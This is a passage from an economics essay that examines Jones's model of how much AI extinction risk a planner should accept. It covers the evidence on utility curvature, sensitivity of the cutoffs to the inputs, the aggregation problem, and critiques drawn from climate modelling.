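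At a 5 percent risk of extinction, a planner with γ = 2 accepts an economic singularity but refuses 4 percent growth. If the technical limits that hold growth to 4 percent also reduce the risk to 2 percent, the planner accepts the slower growth. In general, to make up for the smaller gain, the risk has to fall by about two-thirds when γ is 2 and by 87 percent when γ is 1.01.

The danger may not fall that much, or at all. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Large gains require AI to automate nearly every essential task, but someone can do great harm by disrupting just one. Its example is a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

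Under the production formula, a setback in one task can lower output far more than an equally large improvement raises it. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, σ is 0.3, and nobody can switch between tasks. Making one task ten times as productive raises output by less than 5 percent, while cutting its productivity to a tenth lowers output by 74 percent. Such a collapse is still far from extinction. People could recover from it by restoring the task's productivity, whereas an engineered pandemic might leave nobody to rebuild.

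If Jones is right about the order of events, society could face the danger decades before it receives most of the gains. In that case, the row for a singularity after 34 years is a better guide than the row for an immediate singularity, and a planner with γ = 2 should accept a risk of at most about 2 percent.

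## What evidence says about the curvature of preferences

A planner with γ near 1 cares a great deal about how far technology can raise consumption, while one with γ = 2 cares much less. The evidence doesn't settle which planner is more realistic. Studies of saving mostly imply a γ of about 3 or higher, and studies of work put it near 1. The amounts people pay for safety imply a γ below 1, which would mean that utility has no upper bound.

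These estimates differ partly because each kind of study measures a different aspect of people's preferences, while the standard utility function represents all of them with a single number.

### One number, several jobs

In the standard function, γ determines:

- How fast marginal utility falls as people get richer.
- How much people dislike gambles. For an even chance of doubling their consumption, people would risk losing up to half of it if γ is 1, a third if γ is 2 and about a quarter if γ is 3.
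- How willingly people shift consumption over time. If the interest rate rises by 1 percentage point, people save more at first, and their consumption then grows faster by 1/γ points a year. Economists call 1/γ the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.
- How readily people stake their lives on becoming richer. Given today's value of a year of life, γ determines how quickly that value rises with consumption.

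The standard function therefore can't describe someone who hates gambling but is quite happy to save now and spend later.

### Saving

Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, measured how consumption growth in the twentieth-century United States responded to the expected real interest rate. He found no strong evidence that the elasticity of substitution was above zero. An elasticity of 0.1 would mean a γ of 10, and an elasticity of zero would mean an infinite γ.

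Growiec and Prettner cite Hall among their sources for a γ range of 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably includes the reasonable estimates. But the elasticity in their model is 1/γ, so Hall's result implies a γ well above that range.

In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek (2015) collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity from 169 studies. He found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results, which raises the average by about 0.5. After he corrected for this, the average from national data was zero. For people who own financial assets, it was 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to a γ of roughly 2.5 to 3.3. Havranek considers elasticities above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence. This would rule out any γ below 1.25, including log utility.

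People may also respond weakly to interest rates because they can't borrow or have nothing to invest. A separate meta-analysis by Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2013) found that households in rich countries, and in countries where many people own stocks, shift more of their consumption over time in response to interest rates. Curvature may be lower for richer people, or they may find it easier to save.

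### Work

When wages rise, each hour of work earns more, but people also become richer and need the money less. With log utility, these two effects cancel for someone who lives entirely on wages. With a higher γ, the second effect is stronger, so people work less.

Suppose a 1 percent rise in wages would make people work 0.5 percent more if their income didn't affect how much they valued an extra dollar. Doubling wages would then leave hours unchanged if γ is 1, cut them by 16 percent if γ is 2, and cut them by 24 percent if γ is 3.

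Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, used this reasoning to infer γ from how hours respond to wages and to other income. The working paper, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, drew on 33 studies and found an average γ of about 1. Chetty calculated that γ could exceed 2 only if higher wages reduced work more sharply than they do. People may also need to consume more when they work more, so he used consumption data to bound how much this could change the answer.

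This is fairly good evidence against a γ of 2 or more at ordinary incomes. It can't distinguish a γ slightly below 1 from one slightly above 1, although utility has a ceiling only if γ is above 1.

### Gambles, stocks and insurance

Most studies that infer γ from consumption and asset returns use the standard function, so they can't tell whether they have measured dislike of risk or reluctance to shift consumption over time. Epstein–Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, use separate numbers for the two. They value the future in two steps:

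M = (E[V^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

V₀ = [(1−β)·c^(1−1/ψ) + β·M^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

The first step replaces V, the uncertain value of life from next year onwards, with M, the certain value that a person would consider equally good. Here γ measures only aversion to risk. The second step combines M with this year's consumption, c, to give the value of life from now on, V₀. It uses the elasticity of substitution, ψ, and a yearly discount factor, β. If γ = 1/ψ, people rank their options as they would under the standard function without ū.

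Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that measure it separately from willingness to substitute consumption over time. The raw estimates averaged 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. They found selective publication had inflated the averages about sevenfold, and after they corrected for it, the average was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The paper was published in a journal in 2025 as *Relative Risk Aversion*.

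Selective publication biases the two kinds of estimate of γ in opposite directions. Researchers expect both risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution to be positive, so they tend to publish high values of each. But a high elasticity means a low γ. If correcting for this bias lowers an elasticity from 0.85 to 0.35, the implied γ rises from 1.2 to 2.9. Correcting estimates of risk aversion lowers γ, so the two corrections can move the estimates further apart.

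For this reason, Elminejad and colleagues say that an average risk aversion of 1 doesn't justify log utility. Log utility also requires an elasticity of 1, but the best estimate is about one third. They consider a γ of 3 in the standard function reasonably consistent with the evidence in finance.

Finance studies give higher estimates of γ because stocks have returned much more than safe assets. In the standard theory, the extra return is roughly γ times the covariance between stock returns and consumption growth. Consumption doesn't move much with the stock market, so γ has to be large to explain the gap. Other explanations for high stock returns would reduce the γ needed. Elminejad and colleagues also found that studies of stockholders tend to give lower estimates.

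Economists often choose higher curvature values for their models than the data suggest. Across 200 studies, the most common choice was 10, while the most common estimate was 1. Elminejad and colleagues note that many economists simply cite a 1985 paper in which Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott argued that 10 was a reasonable upper limit.

Estimates of γ based on insurance choices can also be too high, especially when the stakes are small. Suppose someone insures against a 10 percent chance of losing 1 percent of a year's consumption and pays 20 percent more than the expected loss. Curvature alone could explain this only if γ were about 40, and a person with a γ that high would refuse nearly every large gamble. More likely, people buy such insurance because they dislike losses in themselves. Elminejad and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily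 as gains.

### How the value of life rises with income

People's willingness to pay for safety provides a more direct test of the AI models. Let X be the value of a year of life in dollars, u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, u rises by 1/v percent, since v is u divided by u′·c. Marginal utility, u′, falls by γ percent. Dividing u by u′ therefore gives

income elasticity of X = γ + 1/v

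Jones doesn't give this formula, but it follows from his definition of v. At v = 6, a 1 percent rise in consumption should raise the dollar value of a year of life by about 1.2 percent if γ is 1, 2.2 percent if γ is 2, and 3.2 percent if γ is 3.

Researchers have measured this elasticity for the value of a statistical life. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviews more than 60 studies from ten countries on the extra pay workers receive for risking death. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses surveys in which people said what they would pay to reduce the risk of death. The last column of the table shows γ, which is each elasticity minus one sixth.

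| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied γ if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Aldy | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, all countries | 0.94 to 1.05 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The same, after adjusting for other differences | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| The same, richer countries | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| The same, poorer countries | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The level of v is uncertain too. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, put US estimates at around $10 million in 2017 dollars, close to Jones's figure. *The Value of Statistical Life*, which combines six earlier meta-analyses, has a central estimate of $7.0 million and a 90 percent interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. Spreading the figures from the combined analysis over 40 years and dividing by $40,000 of annual consumption gives a v of 4.4, with a range from 1.5 to 7. If people discount later years at 3 percent,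 the 40 years count as about 23, and $10 million implies a v of nearly 11.

None of this makes a γ of 2 plausible. Because 1/v is positive, γ must be smaller than the income elasticity for any v, and the highest elasticity in the table is 1.05. Random errors in measuring income can make the elasticity look too small, but they would have to account for about half of the measured variation in income to turn a true elasticity of 2.2 into a measured 1.05. Errors that large are hard to believe in studies that compare rich countries with poor ones.

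The surveys are also evidence against γ = 2 in poor countries. With γ = 2, the standard function implies that life is worse than death at incomes below $3,212 per person. The poorer group includes countries below that level, yet people there value their safety.

Curvature seems to fall as income rises, and the evidence on saving may show the same pattern. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, also found higher elasticities in poorer populations, and concluded that income explains much of the difference in elasticity between the United States and other countries.

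These studies are especially relevant to Jones's stopping rule, which depends on γ only through how v changes with consumption. If the dollar value of life rises in proportion to consumption, v stays at 6 however rich people become. In that case, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner would never stop using AI.

There are still good reasons not to accept a γ below 1. Most of the evidence compares people or countries with different incomes, while the models describe how the same society would change as it became richer. Wage studies also cover only workers who take dangerous jobs, and surveys ask people to value tiny risks that they may not understand.

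### Health spending

Jones builds on *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, a 2007 paper he wrote with Robert Hall. It argues that it makes sense for people to spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer, because extra years of life keep their value while extra consumption becomes less useful.

In a simple version of this argument, a person divides income between health spending h and other consumption c to maximise years of life multiplied by utility per year. The best choice satisfies

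h/c = ε · v

where ε is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1 percent. If ε is constant and other consumption doubles, the ratio of health spending to other consumption rises by 12 percent when γ is 1 and more than doubles when γ is 2. If γ is below about 0.83, the ratio falls.

The share of American income spent on health has risen greatly since the mid-twentieth century. This suggests a higher γ than the studies of safety do, but the evidence is weak. Medicine has become more effective, the population has aged, and insurance hides much of the cost from patients. Any of these could have raised spending without a change in v.

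### From one person's risks to everyone's survival

Even if economists measured each person's γ perfectly, it might not describe how much risk humanity should take. Growiec and Prettner point out that someone who dies may leave children, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Evolution may therefore have made people more averse to dangers that everyone shares. If each person independently has a 10 percent chance of dying before having children, the survivors can make up the loss by having more children. But if the whole population has a 10 percent chance of dying out in each generation, its chance of surviving 50 generations is about half a percent.

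Growiec and Prettner suggest that a higher discount rate can represent any extra weight people put on extinction. This works for a steady hazard, since treating a 1 percent yearly hazard as 2 percent has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. The approach doesn't work for an immediate one-off risk, because there is no time over which to discount.

Epstein–Zin preferences don't solve the problem either. If γ is above 1 and death has a value of zero, any chance of death makes M zero, so a one-in-a-billion risk is as bad as certain death. To apply these preferences to extinction, economists would have to make a further assumption about how bad death is.

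A simpler way to separate the two attitudes is to let the planner maximise the expected value of lifetime utility raised to a power k. Jones's planner has k = 1, and a smaller k makes the planner more cautious about risking lives. Suppose utility from consumption is logarithmic, AI raises growth to 10 percent, and v is still 6. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 36 percent if k is 1, 20 percent if k is one half, and 4 percent if k is 0.1. With k = 0.1, the planner would accept at most a 7 percent chance of immediate death to double lifetime utility.

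Studies of saving or work can't reveal k, because the people in them aren't risking their lives. Estimates of the value of life don't reveal it either, because any k can produce the same v if ū is adjusted to match.

Growiec and Prettner also suspect that the political leaders and executives who will decide whether to deploy AI have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. A γ of 1 or less might then predict their decisions better than the public's γ would, but that wouldn't mean the decisions were good for everyone else.

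### Incomes that nobody has studied

Jones's planner with log utility would run AI until the average American consumed about $2.2 million a year. According to a 2025 article from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, academics know little about the marginal utility of income below about $14,000 or above about $140,000 (after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size). About 85 percent of American households are within that range.

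The article discusses how analysts should weight the costs and benefits of public policies for rich and poor people. It gives a dollar a weight of 5 at the bottom of the income range and 0.2 at the top. A dollar is therefore worth 25 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, which implies a γ of about 1.4.

The table gives a rough idea of how much the missing evidence matters. It shows the highest immediate risk of death a person would accept to consume more forever rather than stay at today's level. In the middle columns, γ changes once consumption passes $140,000, taken here as 3.5 times today's average.

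| Consumption if the gamble succeeds | γ = 2 throughout | γ = 2, then 1 | γ = 1, then 2 | γ = 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times today's | 11% | 11% | 17% | 17% |
| 55 times | 14% | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 1 million times | 14% | 42% | 27% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 14% | anything below 100% | 27% | anything below 100% |

At every income up to $140,000, people whose γ stays at 2 would behave exactly like people whose γ drops to 1 at higher incomes. The risks of death the two groups would accept for a 55-fold rise in consumption differ by only 6 percentage points. For unlimited consumption, people whose γ stays at 2 would accept a 14 percent risk, while the others would accept any risk short of certain death. Whether utility has a ceiling therefore depends entirely on preferences at incomes outside the range of the evidence, though this matters much less if AI's benefits are large but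 finite.

### What more data could settle

Very rich people could provide some of the missing evidence. Under log utility, someone who consumes $2 million a year should be willing to pay about $20,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a year of life, and with γ = 2 the amount rises to about $500,000. Researchers could compare these amounts with what such people spend on safer travel, preventive medicine and security. They would need to know what the buyers believed about the risks, since money spent on protection that doesn't work would distort the estimate.

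Researchers could also ask the same people about saving, financial gambles and risks of death, to see whether a single γ fits all three. They could also track how the value of life changes within countries as incomes rise, which is closer to the assumptions in the growth models of AI than a comparison of rich and poor countries.

Studies of today's consumers can't show how good life could be with goods that don't exist yet. People's choices show which option they prefer, but not how much better off they feel. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, calls it "logically flawed" to infer the marginal utility of income from risk aversion, and finds a similar error in inferring it from choices over time. Someone may refuse a bet because extra money would add little to their wellbeing, or because they dislike risk itself, and the refusal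 looks the same either way. Hammitt notes that the philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome avoid this problem by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their wellbeing, but we can't test that assumption by observing choices.

In happiness surveys, people rate their wellbeing directly. To infer γ from these ratings, researchers have to assume that a step from 6 to 7 represents the same gain in wellbeing as a step from 8 to 9, and that everyone uses the scale in the same way. If the scale ends at 10, the ratings also can't show whether wellbeing has an upper limit.

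These objections hardly matter for a person deciding whether to risk their own life, who only needs to rank the possible gambles. The same is true of Jones's planner as long as everyone has the same preferences and income. But if poor people would accept a risk of extinction that rich people would refuse, the planner has to weigh one group's gain against the other's loss. Hammitt concludes that choosing these weights requires judgment, because there is no objective way to compare wellbeing between people.

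## How much the answers move, and whether the models can give a probability

Studies of people's choices leave room for a γ anywhere from below 1 to above 3, so it matters how far Jones's results move when γ and the other inputs change. His cutoff for an immediate economic singularity is the easiest to test. With lifespans unchanged, it depends on only four numbers:

p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)·v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)·g₀/r)

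If γ is 2, the value of a year of life (v) is 6, and both growth without AI (g₀) and the effective discount rate (r) are 2 percent, the planner accepts a risk of up to 7.1 percent.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row changes one input and leaves the other three at their starting values.

| Input | Range | Cutoff at the low end | Cutoff at the high end | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
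| γ | 1.5 to 3 | 16.7% | 2.6% | 6.5 |
| v | 3 to 12 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 3.3 |
| r | 1% to 4% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2 |
| g₀ | 1% to 4% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 2 |

Curvature (γ) matters most because it appears in both factors of the formula. The value of life comes second, and the discount rate and ordinary growth tie for last. γ enters the formula only as γ − 1, which rises fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, and the other three inputs also vary fourfold, so the ranking doesn't reflect differences in how widely the inputs vary. Raising γ from 1.5 to 3 has exactly the same effect as raising v from 3 to 12 and cutting r from 4 to 1 percent at the same time.

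If γ, v and r all vary over these ranges at once, the cutoff runs from 0.8 to 32 percent. Values of γ below 1.5 would make the range much wider, because the cutoff is 57 percent at γ = 1.1 and 100 percent at γ = 1.

Some assumptions matter more than v or r, but a ranking of the formula's inputs omits them because they are outside the formula. The cutoff is 30 percent if AI halves death rates, 54 percent if new goods double the ceiling on utility, and 1.9 percent if the singularity arrives 34 years after the danger.

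### Why averaging over γ doesn't work

A planner who is unsure how dangerous AI is can sometimes use the average risk. If the one-off risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0 or 10 percent, and the planner can't learn more before deciding, the planner should act as if it were 5 percent.

When the yearly hazard is uncertain, using its average understates humanity's chance of long-run survival. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year. Humanity then has a 42 percent chance of surviving 200 years, compared with 14 percent if the hazard is 1 percent for certain. Nearly all of that 42 percent comes from the case where the hazard is low.

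Low values of γ dominate in a similar way. Suppose a planner thinks that γ is equally likely to be 1.01, 2 or 3, which give cutoffs for a singularity of 93, 7.1 and 2.6 percent. If the planner maximises expected welfare, they would average welfare across the three values and accept a risk of up to 83 percent, almost entirely because γ might be 1.01. In the units used for Jones's single gamble, welfare per person without AI is between 317 and 350 whichever γ is right. With a singularity it is 325 if γ is 3, 350 if γ is 2, and 5,300 if γ is 1.01. Using the average γ, which is about 2, would give a cutoff of 7.1 percent, and averaging the three cutoffs would give 34 percent.

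Even a 1 percent chance that γ is 1.01 instead of 2 raises the cutoff from 7.1 to 19 percent. If there is any chance that γ is 1 or less, a singularity has infinite expected value and the planner accepts every risk short of certain extinction.

This can happen without infinite consumption. If AI brings 10 percent growth forever and r is 2 percent, welfare is infinite whenever γ is 0.8 or less. Several of the studies of what people pay for safety imply a γ that low. A planner who gave those studies even a little weight would therefore accept almost any gamble, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

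The method also needs a common scale for utility, and none exists. Multiplying a utility function by ten changes no decision that someone makes with that function alone. In an average of several functions, though, it makes that one count ten times as much. The figure of 83 percent assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same under every γ to someone with today's average consumption. Other assumptions are just as consistent with people's behaviour, and they give very different cutoffs for the same planner:

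| What has the same value under every γ | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| An extra dollar for someone who consumes $1 a year | 93% |
| An extra dollar at today's average consumption | 83% |
| A year of life at the ceiling of utility | 34% |
| An extra dollar at ten times today's average | 15% |

The same problem arises when γ differs between people. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone maximises expected utility, and the planner respects any preference that everyone shares, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Economists often use this theorem to justify adding up utilities, but it doesn't supply the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) identifies a "central limitation" of the theorem, which is the need to compare how strongly different people prefer things. The paper avoids this need by working with people's choices, which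 it treats as partly random.

Voting is a simpler way to avoid the comparison. If the three values of γ in the example are equally common, a majority accepts the singularity at any risk below 7.1 percent. But a vote ignores how much each side stands to gain or lose.

A planner could also insist on a policy that is acceptable at every γ. Gan does this for the productivity of safety research, counting a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity the regulator can't rule out. For γ, the limit would depend on the highest value considered possible. The planner would accept at most 2.6 percent if γ could be as high as 3, and 0.2 percent if it could be 10. The choice of policy would then depend on which extreme values the planner rules out, and the evidence is weakest for those values.

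### When experts disagree about the danger

Experts also disagree about what AI will do, and averaging their beliefs has its own problems. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025, retitled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences* in 2026) opens with the example of a policymaker who has to decide how to regulate AI when some experts expect great benefits in medicine and others fear extinction.

His planner maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities but worries that everyone's model of the world may be wrong. He proves that, under certain conditions, such a planner adopts one person's beliefs and never blends the experts' beliefs. The planner avoids blending because a blend may match nobody's understanding of the world. Suppose one expert thinks AI will do what its developers intend and puts the risk at 1 percent, while another thinks control will fail and puts it at 59 percent. The average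 is 30 percent, but neither expert's account of how AI works implies that risk.

With γ = 2, a planner accepts a singularity under the first expert's belief and refuses it under the second's. Mudekereza finds that blending becomes possible again if people have different tastes and share at least some beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reaches a similar result for a different class of preferences. If no single prediction is among everyone's most plausible ones, the planner has to follow just one person's preferences, even when people's views are very close.

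These results concern beliefs about what will happen. Mudekereza's planner still adds up people's utilities, so his work doesn't help choose between values of γ.

### Estimating the danger itself

The estimates of AI risk that economists use in these models range from medians of 5 and 10 percent, in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff.

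Part of the gap exists because the questions differ. The 75 percent figure assumes a particular 18-month race to systems that outperform the best human experts at virtually everything. Gan interprets it as the probability of an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. The survey asked about AI more generally, so someone could believe both figures if they think a takeoff that fast is unlikely.

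Past data can't settle how likely advanced AI is to cause extinction, because AI has so far been too weak to cause it. Even a century of advanced AI without a catastrophe would rule out only hazards above about 3 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. Jones's first planner, who decides how long to use AI, needs to know before starting whether the hazard is below 1.67 percent a year. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 180 years without a catastrophe.

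Regulators would face the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company to a 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors. Gan points out that the regulator would have to observe the hazard itself to enforce this limit. If the assessors estimated 1 percent and the true risk was 3 percent, there would still be a 58 percent chance of no catastrophe in 18 months, so they would probably not discover their mistake.

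The limit is also loose by the standards of Jones's model. In about seven months, a single company operating at the limit would create the full 7.1 percent risk that a planner with γ = 2 accepts for a singularity. Three companies at the limit for 18 months would create a total risk of 42 percent.

### The same argument about climate models

Economists have argued at length in climate economics about whether models can guide policy on a danger nobody can measure. "Integrated assessment models" combine a simple model of the climate with a model of economic growth. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, calls these models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis".

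One of his complaints is that arbitrary inputs decide the result. William Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, and Nicholas Stern's 2007 review implied more than $200. The models differed, but Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, attributes most of the gap to the discount rate. For damage measured in dollars, the rate is

ρ + γ·g

where ρ is the rate at which the planner marks down later utility and g is the growth of consumption. Stern set ρ near zero and γ at 1, while Nordhaus used 1.5 percent and 2. With 2 percent growth, the rates are about 2 and 5.5 percent. A dollar of damage a century from now then counts for about 14 cents today under Stern's assumptions and less than half a cent under Nordhaus's.

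A higher γ usually weakens the case for cutting emissions, because it gives less weight to losses suffered by richer future generations, but in Jones's model it makes the planner more cautious about AI. An economist who wanted to justify caution about both dangers would be tempted to use a low γ for the climate and a high one for AI. Pindyck considers a γ of about 1 to 3 reasonable for policy. Over this range, the cutoff in Jones's formula falls from 100 percent to 2.6 percent.

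Pindyck's more basic objection is that nobody knows the right equations. Nordhaus's model relates lost output to the square of the temperature increase (plus a smaller term), a function Pindyck says is "made up out of thin air". He asks what would happen if the loss depended on the cube instead. If both versions give a 4 percent loss at 4°C of warming, then at 8°C the loss is 14 percent using the square alone and 25 percent using the cube. We can't tell from data on small temperature changes which version is right. Jones's model extrapolates much further, to infinite consumption.

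Modellers often respond to uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with inputs drawn at random. Pindyck replies that the distributions these inputs are drawn from are as arbitrary as the model's equations. He compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent it.

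For example, Jones's 10 million simulations of safety spending all used the same equation, which counted only one year of costs against ten years of protection. Running more simulations would not have revealed this mismatch.

Pindyck recommends a basic sensitivity analysis of the key inputs, which he considers more informative and transparent than Monte Carlo simulation, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018). He would also ask experts to judge the chance of a few catastrophic outcomes, much as analysts had to judge the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War without any data. In his example, climate change has a 20 percent chance of lowering GDP by 10 percent in 50 years, a 10 percent chance of lowering it by 30 percent, and a 5 percent chance of lowering it by half. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of GDP. If the benefit of preventing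 that loss is large at every reasonable discount rate, the case for action is strong.

Jones's cutoff comes close to meeting this standard. It needs four inputs, anyone can check it by hand, and the judgment about the danger comes from outside the model. Pindyck's criticism applies more strongly to models that report a resulting risk. These models can calculate what a guess about the danger implies, but they can't make the guess more accurate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 65 percent chance of survival depends on the hazard they assume for today, and Gan's 8 percent risk depends on the AI Futures Project's 75 percent.

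### Fat tails

Some economists think that ignorance about catastrophe is a reason for caution. Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument in 2009, using uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Warming sets off feedbacks that cause more warming. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the initial amount. An f of 0.8 multiplies the warming by 5, 0.9 by 10 and 0.95 by 20. Modest uncertainty about f therefore leaves a real chance of extreme warming. The resulting probability distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly.

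According to Pindyck's 2013 paper, Weitzman concluded that the relatively high probability of catastrophe suggests a high value for cutting emissions. Pindyck replied in 2011 that a fat tail alone doesn't guarantee that cutting emissions has a high value.

An invented example shows how much depends on γ. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. With γ = 2, each disaster adds about 0.1 to the expected loss of utility, so the total is infinite. With log utility, each disaster adds much less than the one before, and the total is about 0.03.

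Extinction is different because the possible loss is limited. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so people can lose at most the value of their future, and the probability of losing it can't exceed 1. A fat tail therefore can't make the expected loss infinite. When γ is 1 or less, the possible gains from AI have no limit, so uncertainty about extreme outcomes favours taking the gamble. Weitzman's argument would favour caution about AI more strongly if some outcomes were worse than extinction.

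### Outcomes worse than extinction

Advanced AI could conceivably leave people alive but worse off than if they were dead, for instance under a permanent and brutal dictatorship. Jones rules this out by assuming that every failure kills everyone. Setting the utility of death at zero doesn't rule it out on its own, because other outcomes can have negative utility.

Let F be the average welfare from a failure, and let U(AI) and U(no AI) be welfare with successful AI and without AI. The cutoff becomes

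p* = (U(AI) − U(no AI)) / (U(AI) − F)

For an immediate singularity, with Jones's other numbers unchanged, the cutoffs are:

| Average result of a failure | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life half as good as without AI | 97% | 13% | 5.0% |
| Extinction | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| As bad as life without AI is good | 88% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Ten times as bad as that | 56% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

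Even rare outcomes worse than extinction can lower the cutoff substantially. If nine failures in ten mean extinction and the tenth is ten times as bad as life without AI is good, the average failure belongs in the third row, and the cutoff for γ = 2 falls by about half. Failures that leave people with a diminished but worthwhile life raise the cutoff. Growiec and Prettner count some of these as doom, so a cutoff calculated for extinction is too strict for their definition.

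Economists have no evidence about how bad the worst outcomes would be. They can use what people pay for safety to estimate how much people prefer living to dying, but not how much they would prefer dying to something worse. The standard utility function can be used to calculate a value for such outcomes, but the results aren't credible. With γ = 2, life on $400 a year has a utility of −93, which makes it 15 times as bad as the average American's life is good. Many of the poorest people alive have little more than that, so the function implies that their lives are worse than death.

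If there were no limit to how bad a failure could be, even a tiny chance of one could make the planner refuse AI. Unlimited wealth has the opposite effect when γ is 1 or less. A planner who allowed for both possibilities would be weighing infinite gains against infinite losses, so expected welfare would be undefined.

### What the modellers claim

Jones writes that whether to stop AI depends on parameters "that we cannot precisely quantify", and that he uses simple models to study how the answer varies with the setup of the problem. Pindyck accepts this use of models. He considers the early climate models valuable as teaching devices and objects only when economists use them to calculate the best policy.

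By that standard, Jones's work largely succeeds. He shows that infinite consumption may be worth little more than fast growth, and that a planner who cares more about the future may accept more risk if AI lengthens lives. These points aren't obvious, and they don't depend on the exact values of his inputs. His cutoffs, such as 4.9 percent, deserve much less confidence.

In *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski criticises researchers for generally assuming that a planner knows enough to work out the best action. One can instead check which decisions stay the same across all plausible inputs. Combining a γ of 1.5, 2 or 3 with a v of 3, 6 or 12 and an r of 1, 2 or 4 percent gives 27 cases. The table shows in how many of them the planner would accept an immediate singularity if extinction were the only kind of failure.

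| Risk of extinction | Accept if lifespans don't change | Accept if AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| 5% | 16 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| 10% | 9 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| 40% | none | 11 of 27 |
| 75% | none | none |

The inputs hardly affect the planner's decision when the risk is 1 percent or 75 percent. They matter most around the survey's medians of 5 and 10 percent, but only if lifespans don't change. If AI halves death rates, the planner accepts a 5 or 10 percent risk whatever the inputs.

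These counts aren't probabilities, because choosing different values would change them. With γ = 1, the planner would accept a singularity even at a 75 percent risk. Every count also assumes that someone can refuse AI for everyone and that refusing it is safe.
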